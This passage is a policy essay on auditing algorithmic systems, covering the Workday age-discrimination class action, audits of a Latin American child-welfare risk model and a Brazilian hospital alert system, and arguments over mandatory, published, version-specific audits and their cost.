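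The November filings are mostly about whether the applicants belong in one case. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored these applicants. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer enables and configures them separately.

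The court has not decided whether the software discriminates, so the case is not yet evidence of bias. It does show why an employer should log, for every application, whether a tool scored it, which feature and settings the tool used, and what happened next. Without that log, the employer cannot test whether the tool treats groups differently and will struggle to answer a claim.

### Published audits in the Global South

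External testing of live systems is rare outside Europe and North America. In their July 2026 review, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published external audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over ten years. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

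The review identifies four recurring faults, all of which appear in a model that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country on their risk of needing protection. The foundation Eticas, for which both researchers write, audited the model in 2019 and 2020.

| Fault | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| A target chosen because it is easy to predict | From five candidates, the developers chose entry into a programme that separates children from their families |
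| A performance figure that hides mistakes | The headline score was 0.94, but the model missed 27% of the children who were later separated |
| People absent from the training data | The model scores 16- and 17-year-olds and children without data on their parents, though the developers had excluded both groups from training |
| Bias that survives removal of a protected attribute | Indigenous children had higher predicted risk, although the model did not use indigenous status |

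The headline score is the probability that a child who was later separated ranks above a child who was not. It does not depend on how common separation is, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the rarity of separation inflates it. The score misleads because it does not measure performance at any particular threshold.

About 3 in 1,000 children are separated from their families, and the system raises alerts for the top 5% of scores. Among 100,000 children, it would therefore flag 5,000, while about 300 would be separated. If it flags 73% of those 300, 219 flags are right by the model's own target and 4,781, or 96%, are wrong. Some of those 4,781 children may still need help, but the target cannot be used to identify them.

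The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it. By contrast, the Inter-American Development Bank published Eticas's audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its alerts were right for 68% of the men but 39% of the women. The audit used 2,874 records that the developer supplied from one hospital, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

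The review shows convincingly how little outsiders can read. Its evidence for how often the four faults occur is weaker, because it comes from the researchers' own evaluations and only the child-welfare model illustrates all four in detail. The researchers also work as auditors and want funders to require audits, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

### Whether audits should be mandatory

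Every evaluation in Eticas's record took place because a funder chose to pay for it, and the more alarming of the two reports stayed secret. This is the best argument for a legal duty to audit, and particularly to publish the results. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point to medicine, where journals have required researchers to register trials in advance since 2005. Among large, publicly funded trials on heart disease, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall, but registration also made it harder to choose a favourable outcome after seeing the data. An audit law could similarly require system owners to register their metrics and limits before the test.

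New York's law shows the danger of writing one narrow metric into a statute. Employers have little reason to measure anything else, and they can use a good ratio to deflect more serious questions. A better law would require selection rates for each position or decision, and error rates wherever outcome data exist. It could let the system's owner choose further metrics, provided the owner justifies the choice in the published report.

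Dependence on the client is harder to remove. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to accept the client's data and definitions. Publishing the audit helps, because other experts can criticise weak work, but only if the contract guarantees publication before anyone knows the result. A regulator could also assign auditors and collect the fee from the owner. But the profession is still young. Kim and colleagues describe standard training and accreditation as only beginning, and in a 2022 survey cited by Galdon Clavell and Magaard, just 37% of self-described practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. If the law suddenly required audits of thousands of organisations, the result would probably be many superficial reports.

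Audit results also go out of date. Three of the four language models in Facchini's first round had disappeared within a year, so a yearly audit of such a system may describe a model that nobody uses any more. The law should require a new audit after major changes as well as every year. Auditors should state in every report which version it covers, and the owner should withdraw the claim to have passed when that version goes out of use.

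The cost objection is strongest for small organisations. If an audit costs €20,000, an employer that screens 100 applicants a year pays €200 for each, while one that screens 10,000 pays €2. The smaller employer also learns less from the audit, because 100 applicants are too few to detect anything but a very large gap. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say their own audits were inexpensive, but they attribute this to experience from several hundred earlier audits, which a new auditor would not have.

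Laws differ in how they treat smaller companies. California's rules exempt smaller businesses unless they handle or sell a lot of personal data. The EU simplifies the paperwork for smaller companies, while Colorado makes no exception for size. Revenue is a poor basis for an exemption, since a small company can sell a tool that screens a million people.

Placing the main duty on the supplier would make more sense, because it can combine data from many customers and spread the cost. The supplier would have to publish overall results and results by type of job and by customer, with names removed where necessary. A small employer would then check only what the supplier cannot see: its own settings, how its staff use the scores, and complaints from people it rejected. Large employers and public authorities have enough cases and money to run their own full audits. The argument for a full audit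 is stronger for public authorities, because a person who needs a benefit cannot apply to a different welfare office.
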